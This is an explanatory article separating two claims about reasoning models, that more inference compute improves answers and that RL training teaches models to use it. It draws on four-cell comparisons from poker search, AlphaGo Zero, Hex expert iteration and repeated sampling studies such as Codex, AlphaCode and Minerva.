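# Inference compute and reinforcement-learning training in reasoning models: two claims and which of them was new

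## Two kinds of compute and the two claims made about them

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (RL), to write a long stretch of intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic had similar models within months. On hard mathematics, programming and science questions, these models scored far above the models they were built from. Developers had changed how they trained the models before release, and the models also used far more computation on each question. People have often described these two changes as a single discovery, but settling much of the disagreement about what o1 achieved, and what further progress would require, depends on distinguishing them.

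### Who pays, and when

"Compute" is the amount of calculation a task takes. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the ones before it (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). The amount of calculation therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text.

Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question after training. Many papers call it test-time compute. RL training compute is the computation a developer uses for reinforcement learning after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

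The developer pays for the RL once per model, however many people use it. Inference costs money for every question, and whoever asks usually pays. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* explains that customers cannot see the reasoning tokens through the programming interface but still pay for them. An answer on the company's community forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives an example in which 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens. OpenAI also lets the customer choose a "reasoning effort" for each request, so the same trained model can cost much more on one question than on another.

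The difference in timing matters a lot at scale, because a training cost can be spread over many questions and an inference cost can't. In *Teaching AI to reason*, Todd (2025) guessed that the compute for DeepSeek's RL stage cost about $1 million, which comes to a tenth of a cent per question over a billion questions. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord estimated that RL raised the total training cost of the first reasoning models to about 1.01 times that of their base models, while most of the headline results needed about 30 times as much inference. He added that frontier developers already spent more on running their models than on training them, so the factor of 30 applies to the larger expense.

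The boundary between the two kinds of compute is somewhat blurry. An RL run consists largely of the model writing answers, which is physically the same operation as inference. That work still counts as RL training compute because the developer does it before release and pays for it once. Some research methods also update a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) while it is working on a user's question. Sebastian Raschka's article *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference* describes one of these as hard to classify as either training or inference.

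### What the reinforcement learning does

Suppose a model is being trained on a mathematics problem with a known answer. It writes several attempts, and a checker scores each one, say 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides by Noam Brown of OpenAI (Brown, 2026), reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts per question. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token sequences in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Over many problems, the model's output shifts toward whatever tended to precede a correct answer, which sometimes includes writing for longer. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, but the model must sometimes succeed, or there is nothing to make more likely. Todd gives this as the reason the approach seemed not to work before 2023, when single steps were so unreliable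 that long chains almost never reached a right answer.

The checker in that story is a verifier, which is anything that judges candidate answers, such as a test suite for code, a proof checker or another trained model. *Lecture 5*, on the rise of reasoning models, identifies mathematics and code as the domains where the scores are unambiguous. Training uses the verifier's scores to change the model. At inference, a verifier can also pick the best of several answers to a user's question, which leaves the model unchanged.

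"Base model" here means the model before the reinforcement learning in question. Some writers reserve the term for a model that has had only pre-training, and R1-Zero started from a base model in that sense too. Todd describes o1 as built on GPT-4o, which was already a polished chat product. If so, GPT-4o is o1's base model only in the broader sense used here.

Scores in this field are usually pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a question is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. It is a more generous measure because it gives credit for a correct attempt that somebody still has to find among the k.

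### One longer chain or many attempts

A model can use more inference compute on a question in two basic ways. In sequential inference, it writes a longer chain of thought or revises its earlier answer. In parallel inference, it makes many separate attempts, and a vote or a verifier picks one. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) divides the success of parallel inference into coverage, which is the likelihood that at least one attempt is right, and the quality of the step that selects an answer. A system with excellent coverage and a poor selector can produce the right answer and still submit a wrong one. Hybrid methods combine the two approaches, for example by running several chains and letting each build on a sample of the others.

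The choice affects how much compute is used and how long the user waits. A chain of thought is serial, as Brown notes, so a long enough one keeps the user waiting no matter how many chips are available. Parallel attempts can all run at once, but he considers them a less efficient use of compute. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found parallel attempts more efficient in an experiment with two openly available reasoning models, QwQ and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It prompted the models to revise their answers for 40 steps and compared this with 10 parallel samples. For the same number of tokens, the parallel samples raised coverage considerably more. They also used less compute per token, since every new token in a long sequence has to take account of everything before it. This conflicts with Brown's view less than it seems to, because he was talking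 about the chain that a model writes unprompted as a result of its training, whereas the experiment prompted models to keep revising. Coverage also leaves out the problem of selecting an answer from the samples.

Both routes have diminishing returns. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* that with independent attempts, once the easy problems are solved, each further problem often takes exponentially more compute. Their own experiments test the sequential route. Across 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark, they looked for "attractors", sets of answers that the process rarely leaves once it reaches them. On average, 53.8% of runs had entered one within the first four rounds. Some attractors contain the correct answer, but in those that do not, further rounds achieve almost nothing. Alternating between two different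 models cut the share of runs caught this early by 21.2 percentage points, and the runs then found 3.3 points more correct answers than parallel sampling did. This modest gain suggests that part of the plateau comes from the method and not from the difficulty of the problems.

The size of an inference budget is not enough to compare models, because it also matters how the tokens are divided. A model may gain little from spending 30,000 tokens on one chain but a lot from splitting them across thirty short attempts.

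### The two claims, apart and then merged

The inference claim is that a model answers better when it uses more compute on each question. Testing it means varying the inference budget of one trained model while keeping its weights fixed. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) includes this condition in its definition of test-time scaling, which is the use of extra resources at inference "without modifying the model weights". The claim doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it could be true of a model trained without it, or of a chess program.

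The training claim is that RL teaches a model to use inference compute. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes the training side separately. He says that in 2024, using RL to train models to generate chains of thought became "a new focus of scaling". Testing the training claim takes more work because it requires raising the inference budget by the same amount for the model before and after RL, then checking whether the model gains more after RL.

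This is easily confused with a simpler effect, in which RL makes the model better at the budget it already had. Ord calls that gain the RL boost and measures it at a fixed number of output tokens. He thinks that in the first reasoning models RL gave a notable boost at equal length and also "unlocked" the productive use of chains about 30 times longer, and that the second effect contributed much more.

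In ordinary discussion, people conflate the two claims. In a comment under *Teaching AI to reason*, a writer who is almost certainly Todd (he is replying to a reader who refers to "your post") classes RL on chains of thought as post-training, not test-time compute. He adds that people sometimes "lump them together as both 'inference scaling'", which he finds confusing. The post itself presents RL as the new paradigm and longer thinking as one of several further improvements that RL makes possible.

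The survey by Zhang and colleagues is a clear published example of lumping the two kinds of compute together. It introduces test-time scaling as a family of methods that allocate additional computation during inference. But alongside parallel, sequential and hybrid scaling, it lists "internal scaling", which it defines by a training procedure that turns an initial model M₀ into a new model M₁ that determines how long to reason. Under "how to scale", it also reviews reinforcement learning algorithms at length. By the definition in *Trust but Verify!*, none of this training is test-time scaling, because it changes the weights. *TTRL* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning at test time, lumps the two together more briefly when its paragraph on test-time scaling presents DeepSeek-R1, a product of RL training, as a representative advance in the area.

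Training compute and inference compute should have separate names, because a model can use more inference without any new training, as it does in repeated sampling. The habit of using one name for both is understandable, since RL training typically produces models that write longer answers, which cost more to generate. *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference* describes this training as "inherently linked to inference scaling" for that reason.

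The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows a milder form. Its passage on reasoning systems says they perform better because they generate and compare several answers within the chain of thought, and that performance depends "in part" on inference compute. The "in part" is accurate, but the passage does not identify the other part. The chart beside it plots the scores of s1, a model whose developers fine-tuned it on a small set of worked examples and left RL for future work. The chart therefore supports the inference claim but is not evidence about the training claim. RL had become standard by then. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers now use it on all major general-purpose models to improve their reasoning.

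### Four scores instead of two

A typical announcement compares an old model answering briefly with a new model thinking at length. The difference between their scores could come from the RL training, the extra inference compute, or both. Separating the two effects requires at least four scores, with the base model and the RL-trained model each tested at a small and a large inference budget. In the invented example below, scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly.

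| | Small budget | Large budget | Gain from the larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| RL-trained model | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Gain from RL | 10 | 35 | |

The announcement would report a 50-point rise, from 20% to 70%. Suppose one analyst changes the training first. RL raises the score from 20% to 30%, and the larger inference budget then raises it to 70%, so this analyst credits RL with 10 points and inference with 40. Another analyst changes the budget first. The score rises from 20% to 35%, and RL then raises it to 70%, so this analyst credits inference with 15 points and RL with 35. Both analysts' arithmetic is correct, but the first will write that the progress came mostly from inference and the second that it came mostly from training.

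They disagree because 25 of the 50 points appear only when both changes are present. Statisticians call this quantity the interaction:

interaction = (RL, large) − (RL, small) − (base, large) + (base, small) = 70 − 30 − 35 + 20 = 25

The total then consists of 10 points from RL alone, 15 from the larger budget alone and 25 more from combining them. Each analyst credits those 25 points to whichever change came last. Splitting them evenly, as the Shapley value from game theory does, gives RL 22.5 points and inference 27.5. This split is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't show what would happen if only one of the changes were made.

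In the table, the inference claim is about the gains in the right-hand column, and in this example it is true of both models. The training claim is that the interaction is positive. Ord's RL boost is the bottom row, and its size depends on the budget: 10 points at the small one and 35 at the large. The question of what share of the gain came from RL and what share from inference has no single answer here, because the interaction is half the total. If the RL-trained model had scored 45% at the large budget, the interaction would have been zero, and both analysts would have credited RL with 10 points and inference with 15.

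Whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale. Suppose more compute takes a base model from 5% to 10% and an RL-trained one from 30% to 47.5%. In percentage points, the interaction is 12.5. In odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), there is no interaction, because the extra compute multiplied both models' odds by about 2.1. The interaction in the table's example remains when measured in odds, since the larger budget multiplies the base model's odds by about 2.2 and the RL-trained model's by about 5.4. With real data, it is worth checking both scales before concluding that RL taught a model to use compute.

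The cells are hard to fill accurately, partly because outsiders often have to guess which base model a reasoning model came from. The budgets are also hard to match, because RL changes how much a model writes even when the user asks for no reasoning. Ord's *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* discusses a comparison by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, in which a reasoning model with its thinking switched off still wrote a chain of thought about twice as long as the base model's, so the "small budget" differed between the two rows.

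Most of the evidence on reasoning models therefore covers only some of the four cells, and the rest have to be inferred. Studies of repeated sampling can fill the base model's row without involving RL. One of OpenAI's two o1 charts varies the training, and the other varies the budget. Ord's chart of Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows scores for the reasoning model at several budgets but only one score for its presumed base model. This leaves the base model's large-budget cell empty, and nobody can calculate the interaction without it.

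## Game-playing programs: search at play time and training before it

Developers of game-playing programs were using both kinds of compute long before reasoning models existed. A program uses inference compute when it looks ahead before it moves. Its developers do the training, or any other long calculation, once beforehand. Search is usually separate code with an adjustable size, so researchers can change it and leave everything else alone. Such experiments are therefore fairly common in games, though they are scarce for language models.

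### Chess and poker

The chess programs of the Deep Blue era come close to isolating the effect of inference compute. Such a program searches through its legal moves, the opponent's replies, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions with a human-written formula based on material, king safety and similar features, then picks the move with the best outcome if both sides play well. Searching one move deeper multiplies the computation, but it tends to make the program stronger even with the same formula, because a deeper search catches tactics that the formula misses. None of this requires learning, because people supplied the knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes the resulting programs as superhuman but "highly tuned to their domain".

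Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, measured how much search helps without learning in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of stones. Their plain search program was given only the rules and evaluated positions by playing them out at random. With twice as much search, this untrained program improved slightly, winning 56% of games against the original version.

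Poker is harder to search because players can't see each other's cards. The best chess move depends only on the position on the board, but the best way to continue a poker hand can depend on what the opponent would have won by playing differently earlier. A program therefore can't safely solve the rest of the hand in isolation. Developers mostly computed a whole strategy in advance instead, and Brown recalls that the annual computer poker competition "turned into a competition of scaling models".

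Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, too many to handle one by one. Developers grouped similar situations into "buckets" and computed one way of playing for each bucket. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, call such a precomputed strategy a blueprint. They added search during play. Once certain shared cards are on the table, the program recomputes the rest of the hand in finer detail, under constraints that keep the new strategy consistent with the blueprint.

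They tested this on three simplified poker games and measured exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses to a perfect opponent than ideal play would. It is measured in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, and lower is better. The smallest blueprint had 200 buckets, and the largest had 30,000 in the two flop games and 20,000 in the turn game. The results in the search columns all come from just one of their methods.

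| Game | Smallest blueprint, no search | Smallest blueprint, search | Largest blueprint, no search | Largest blueprint, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop game | 88.7 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop game | 283.7 | 49.1 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn game | 684.6 | 113.3 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In the small flop game, adding search to the smallest blueprint was worth about as much as making the blueprint 150 times larger. Search was worth far more in the turn game, where it cut exploitability by a factor of six, while making the blueprint 100 times larger only halved it. At that rate, a blueprint would have to be about 180,000 times larger, with some 36 million buckets, to match search. This extrapolation is shaky because the turn stage has only about 55 million distinct situations for each sequence of bets, and a blueprint with nearly that many buckets would involve very little approximation.

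These are complete four-cell comparisons, and in all of them the interaction is negative, meaning that search added less when the prepared strategy was better. In the small flop game, search reduced the small blueprint's exploitability by 79.1 but the large blueprint's by only 7.4. Some of that difference was inevitable because exploitability can't go below zero. But the proportional gain also shrank, from a factor of 9.3 to 5.3, and it shrank in the other two games as well. Under the training claim about reasoning models, the interaction should be positive, though the blueprints here were prepared with an equilibrium-finding algorithm, not reinforcement learning.

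More computation during play could also make a strategy easier to exploit. A simpler search method, which assumed that both players had followed the blueprint up to that point, did well in most of the tests, but with the largest blueprint in the large flop game it raised exploitability from 41 to 397.

In 2015, the poker program Claudico lost to four top professionals over 80,000 hands. Libratus, which relied on these search techniques, became the first program to beat top professionals at the two-player no-limit game. Search eventually made strong play possible on modest hardware. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos built a master-level program that ran on a 4-core processor with 16 GB of memory, and they estimated that a program this strong would previously have needed a supercomputer.

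### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

People designed the formula that chess programs used to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, used a neural network instead. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how likely the current player is to win. The program then uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and devotes most of the computation to the promising ones.

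Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the procedure. For every move in the tree, the program stores P, the probability that the network gave the move; N, the number of times the search has tried it; and Q, the average estimate for the positions reached through it. One round of search, called a simulation, goes as follows:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N). It repeats this until it reaches a position where the tree ends.
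2. It runs the network once on that position, which gives a win estimate and new values of P for the moves available there.
3. It goes back along the path, adds 1 to each N and updates each Q to include the new estimate.

U is large for a move that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried, so the network's initial probabilities determine which moves the search explores early on. If a move's continuations turn out badly, its Q falls and the search tries other moves. After a set number of simulations, the program picks its move according to how often the search visited each one. Giving the program more time per move lets it run more simulations but doesn't change the network's weights.

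Silver and colleagues rated several programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point advantage means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The same network reached 3,055 when it played its most probable move without looking ahead. With a gap of 2,130 points, the version without search would practically never beat the version with it.

The lower rating, which AlphaGo Zero's network achieved with a single evaluation per move, nearly matched that of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan was rated 3,144 in the same tournament with a full search running on 176 graphics processors (GPUs). Reinforcement learning was only part of the reason, because AlphaGo Zero's network also had a better design. In a separate test with fixed training data and a fixed thinking time, Silver and colleagues found that one change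 to the architecture raised the rating by over 600 points and another added around 600 more.

The paper also reports AlphaGo Zero's strength over three days of training, with thinking time fixed at 0.4 seconds per move. After 36 hours, it passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. So the paper varies training and search one at a time while holding the other fixed, much as OpenAI's pair of o1 charts did seven years later. Neither measurement shows how much a half-trained network would have gained from five seconds of search.

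### How search became skill

AlphaGo Zero also searched during training. In the three-day run it played 4.9 million games against itself, using 1,600 simulations per move. The search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so training adjusted the network's move probabilities toward the search's choices and its win estimates toward the games' actual results. The improved network then made the search stronger, which produced better training examples for the next round.

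Anthony and colleagues independently developed the same method and named it expert iteration, where the search is the expert and the network is the apprentice. Their program spent most of its training time searching. This search counts as training compute, just as generating answers during an RL run does.

Their first experiment shows how much a network can learn from search. They trained a network to imitate a search of 10,000 simulations per move, using about 400,000 example moves. The network then won 87 of 162 games against that search without using any lookahead. Producing the examples took roughly 4 billion simulations, and the network saves 10,000 each time it moves. After 400,000 moves, it has saved as many simulations as the examples required, leaving aside the compute used to train and run it.

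The network also made further search more productive. A search guided by the network beat a plain search with the same number of simulations in 97% of games. Consulting the network roughly doubled the time per simulation, so the fair comparison is with a plain search given twice as many simulations, which beat the original plain search in only 56% of games. The guided search gained about 600 Elo points and the doubled search about 40.

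As training went on, later apprentices (networks playing without lookahead) comfortably beat earlier experts (searches guided by older networks). The finished program, using 10,000 simulations, won 59.3% of its games against MoHex, a championship program using 100,000. Training had more than made up for a tenfold disadvantage in search, even though MoHex also had a hand-built theorem prover to rule out bad moves. Search was still useful after training. AlphaGo Zero had trained this way for 40 days before the tournament in which search added 2,130 points.

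### Jones's exchange rate

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search in the game Hex, using AlphaZero, a generalisation of the AlphaGo Zero method to other games. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from a single layer with one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each, and saved about 2,800 copies at intervals during training. The training took only about 500 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards. Another program can play perfectly on boards this small, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure how far each model fell short.

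During training, every search used 64 nodes, where a node is one position in the search tree. With play-time search also fixed at 64 nodes, ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo points, up to the level of perfect play. Jones then took a selection of the saved 9×9 models and varied the play-time search from 1 node to 512. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reuses some of this data, points out that the training search stayed at 64 nodes, so any differences in a given model's rating come entirely from play-time search. The ratings rose substantially with more search before levelling off, which supports the inference claim.

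The two sets of measurements together show that for each tenfold increase in training compute, a player could use about one-fifteenth as much compute during play and stay at the same strength.

The trade continues until the search is down to a single node and there is nothing left to cut. Since the logarithm of 15 is about 1.18, all the players of a given strength lie close to a line:

log₁₀(play-time compute) ≈ constant − 1.18 × log₁₀(training compute)

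If one rate holds across the whole range, extra search raises a lightly trained network's rating about as much as a heavily trained one's, at least in the middle of the range, where ratings rise steadily with compute. The interaction between search and training there would be close to zero.

The rate also suggests how to divide compute between training and play. At a fixed strength, raising training compute by 1% lets the developer cut play-time compute by about 1.18%. Total compute is therefore lowest when training compute is about 1.18 times all the play-time compute the program will ever use, a roughly equal split.

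Jones had expected play-time compute to be much "cheaper" than training compute and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's eventual explanation was that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across every position that might come up.

Ord cites Jones and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson for the estimate that inference must grow roughly 1,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in training. Jones's own rate gives 15 × 15, or 225. Ord's figure is more than four times as high, and he doesn't explain how he combined the two sources. The difference may not matter much in a rough estimate, but it grows to about twentyfold when Ord squares his figure to convert it into RL compute, which gives a million where Jones's rate would give about 50,000.

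Jones and Ord also mean different things by "training". All of Jones's training was reinforcement learning from random play, whereas Ord applies the rate to the pre-training of language models. For RL in OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimates that a tenfold increase in training compute is equivalent to only about three times as much inference, compared with fifteen times in Hex.

It is unclear whether the Hex rate holds even for other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but Jones measured the trade-off between training and search only on the 9×9 Hex board.

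### What does not carry over to language models

Tree search depends on exact rules. A Go program can try a move, compute the exact position that results, and continue until the rules determine a win or a loss. This is why search helped even the untrained Hex program. A language model writing a legal argument has no equivalent rules. Each step has countless possible wordings, and there may be no agreed way to judge whether the finished argument succeeded. Mathematics and code are the closest to games, because a checker can often score the result.

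The training signal differs too. In expert iteration, search supplies a better move for each position in the training data. RL for reasoning models usually doesn't use search this way, and instead makes whole attempts more or less likely according to their scores. This approach is closer to REINFORCE, an older method that Anthony and colleagues also tried in Hex, where it learned more slowly than expert iteration and ended up weaker.

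For the two claims, the most important difference between game-playing programs and reasoning models is that people wrote the programs' search procedure. They chose the rule for selecting moves and tuned its constants by hand. Training improved the network that the search used but did not change the procedure. AlphaGo Zero could therefore use more compute by running more simulations, without being trained to do so. In a reasoning model, the weights determine which approaches the model tries in its chain of thought, when it checks a result and when it stops. Reinforcement learning can improve the individual steps and the use of extra steps at the same time, which makes the two effects much harder to separate.

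Well before o1, in Imbue's February 2023 interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown noted that language models still used a fixed amount of computation at inference and that the methods used in poker and Go had been "always relatively domain specific". He thought a truly general way to use more computation at inference could bring huge gains. By May 2024 he was at OpenAI, and the abstract of his lecture *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI* (2024) still listed applications beyond games as potential future work.

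Reasoning beyond games seems to require a model that is already capable. AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because the rules and the search gave it something to learn from. A chain of thought has no such rules to keep it on course, so the model must already be good enough to produce useful next steps. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Latent Space's hosts wrote after a later interview with Brown that the move to reasoning models could only have happened after GPT-4.

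## Sampling many answers and choosing one

A language model can answer the same question many times. It draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, so two attempts usually differ and may reach different answers. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers sampled repeatedly to use more inference compute on models that, with one partial exception, had no reinforcement learning for reasoning. They could increase the number of attempts without changing the weights, so their results test the inference claim directly. They also had to choose which answer to submit, often without a reliable checker.

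### Counting attempts

OpenAI's Codex was a GPT model trained further on public Python code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests (small checks that a function returns the right outputs). Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one solution that passed the tests for 70.2% of them.

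Three example problems from the Codex paper show how such a jump arises. Codex's chance of passing in one attempt was 0.9 on the first, 0.17 on the second and 0.005 on the third, an average of 36%. If p is the chance of passing in one attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts passes is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with k unless p is 0 or 1. The average over the three problems therefore rises to 63% with ten attempts and 80% with a hundred. With a hundred attempts, the chance on the hardest problem is 39%.

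In practice nobody knows p. Drawing exactly k attempts and checking whether any passes gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts are correct and we want pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain neither correct attempt, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. Estimating p as 2/10 and computing 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67 is simpler but gives results that are too low on average, because overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

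Temperature, a sampling setting, controls how varied the attempts are, and its best value also depends on k. For a smaller Codex model, the best value was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since variety helps only when somebody can pick out the successes.

### Tests, verifiers and votes

Pass@100 assumes a perfect way of choosing among the 100 attempts. Chen and colleagues also tried an imperfect one with Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt and 77.5% when the unit tests were used to choose among 100 attempts. Choosing the attempt with the highest average log-probability instead solved only 44.5%, losing about five-sixths of the gain. Power sampling, a much later method, makes better use of the same probabilities.

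One alternative is to train a model to choose the answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* for GSM8K, their set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model to write solutions, drew 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each one by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. Given a new question, the first model writes 100 solutions and the system submits the one the verifier scores highest, which is best-of-n with n = 100.

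With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model answering once. Cobbe and colleagues equate this with a 30-fold increase in model size. However, generating 100 solutions with a 6-billion-parameter model and scoring them with a verifier of the same size takes roughly seven times as much computation as generating one answer with the larger model. Part of the gain also came from training the verifier. Cobbe and colleagues isolated the effect of additional inference compute by keeping both models fixed and varying only the number of solutions. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions and then declined, probably because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

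Filtering takes less work in programming contests, because each problem statement includes a few example inputs and outputs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that wrote up to a million programs per problem but could submit only ten. To keep the programs varied, it wrote half in Python and half in C++, and put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt. It discarded every program that failed the examples, which removed about 99% of them. That could still leave thousands, so it ran the remaining programs on extra inputs and grouped those that behaved identically. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, because correct programs agree with one another while wrong ones tend to differ. The table gives the percentage of validation problems that the 41-billion-parameter model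 solved.

| Programs written per problem | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without grouping | 16.9 | 23.9 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| With grouping | 21.0 | 26.2 | 31.8 | 34.2 |

At the upper end, grouping helped as much as sampling ten times more programs. AlphaCode's average rank was within the top 54.3% of participants in simulated entries to ten Codeforces contests. It is the partial exception mentioned above, because its fine-tuning used a variant of GOLD, an offline RL algorithm that trains on existing solutions. However, the weights are the same throughout each row of the table.

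A majority vote is simpler still, and it suits mathematics questions with a short final answer. The model writes several solutions, and the system submits the most common final answer. Wang and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 and called it self-consistency. It works because wrong solutions tend to give many different answers, so the correct answer is often the most common.

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) applied the vote to Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model trained further on next-token prediction over mathematical web pages and papers. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the largest Minerva scored 33.6% with one answer and 50.3% with a vote over 64 answers. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 43.4% with a vote over 256 answers, well above the one-answer score of the largest model,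 which is almost nine times its size.

Their GSM8K results, combined with the PaLM scores they quote from earlier papers, also fill all four cells for a kind of training other than RL. The scores are percentages for the 540-billion-parameter models.

| | One answer | Vote over 40 answers | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 56.5 | 74.4 | 17.9 |
| Minerva | 58.8 | 78.5 | 19.7 |

The interaction between the extra training and voting is only 1.8 points, so the training barely changed how much the model gained from more inference. PaLM could get most of the improvement from 56.5% to 78.5% without that training. Voting multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 for PaLM and 2.6 for Minerva, so there may be a small interaction on that scale too.

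In his slides, Noam Brown cites Minerva's jump on MATH as his example of scaling inference by consensus, and adds that the gain "flatlines before 100 samples".

### Why the submitted answer stops improving

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown (not the Noam Brown of the poker programs), Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On 128 MATH problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000, where coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. They also tried choosing one answer by majority vote, by the score of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any method was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

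The following identity separates the two parts:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is chosen, given that one exists)

With 100 attempts this is 0.829 × 0.489 = 0.405, and with 10,000 it is 0.984 × 0.421 = 0.414. The extra 9,900 attempts produced correct answers to many more problems, but the picker's success rate on problems with at least one correct answer fell almost enough to cancel the gain. This is expected, because the problems that take thousands of attempts to solve are those where perhaps one attempt in a hundred or fewer is right, and these are the hardest for any picker.

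For a majority vote, the plateau follows from the mathematics. *Inference Scaling Laws* proves that the vote converges to the model's most probable answer as the number of samples grows, so the score can't exceed the share of problems on which that answer is correct (*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024)). *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a bound on the speed. If the correct answer has probability p and some wrong answer has a higher probability q, the chance that a vote over N samples picks the correct one is at most

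exp(−N(√q − √p)²)

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. At least one of ten samples will be correct 97% of the time. But a vote that chooses the most common answer will pick the right one at most 49% of the time with 100 samples, and less than 0.1% of the time with 1,000. On a problem like this, using more inference compute to draw samples brings coverage (the chance that at least one sample is correct) close to 100%, but it also makes the submitted answer almost always wrong.

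An imperfect checker limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the model gets a problem right 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker accepts 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so a random choice among them is right 17% of the time, the same as with 1,000 attempts. When a trained verifier instead submits the answer it scores highest, more attempts can even reduce accuracy, as Cobbe and colleagues found beyond 400 solutions.

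Where a reliable checker exists, higher coverage means more problems solved, as with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. It is less clear that this holds for software. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub, Brown and colleagues raised the share of issues that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. But the 56% includes every issue for which any attempt passed the benchmark's grading tests, and a programmer with a new bug usually has no such tests yet. AlphaCode's results with ten submissions are a more realistic measure. The tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues also gave inconsistent results on the same code, although leaving those issues out made little difference.

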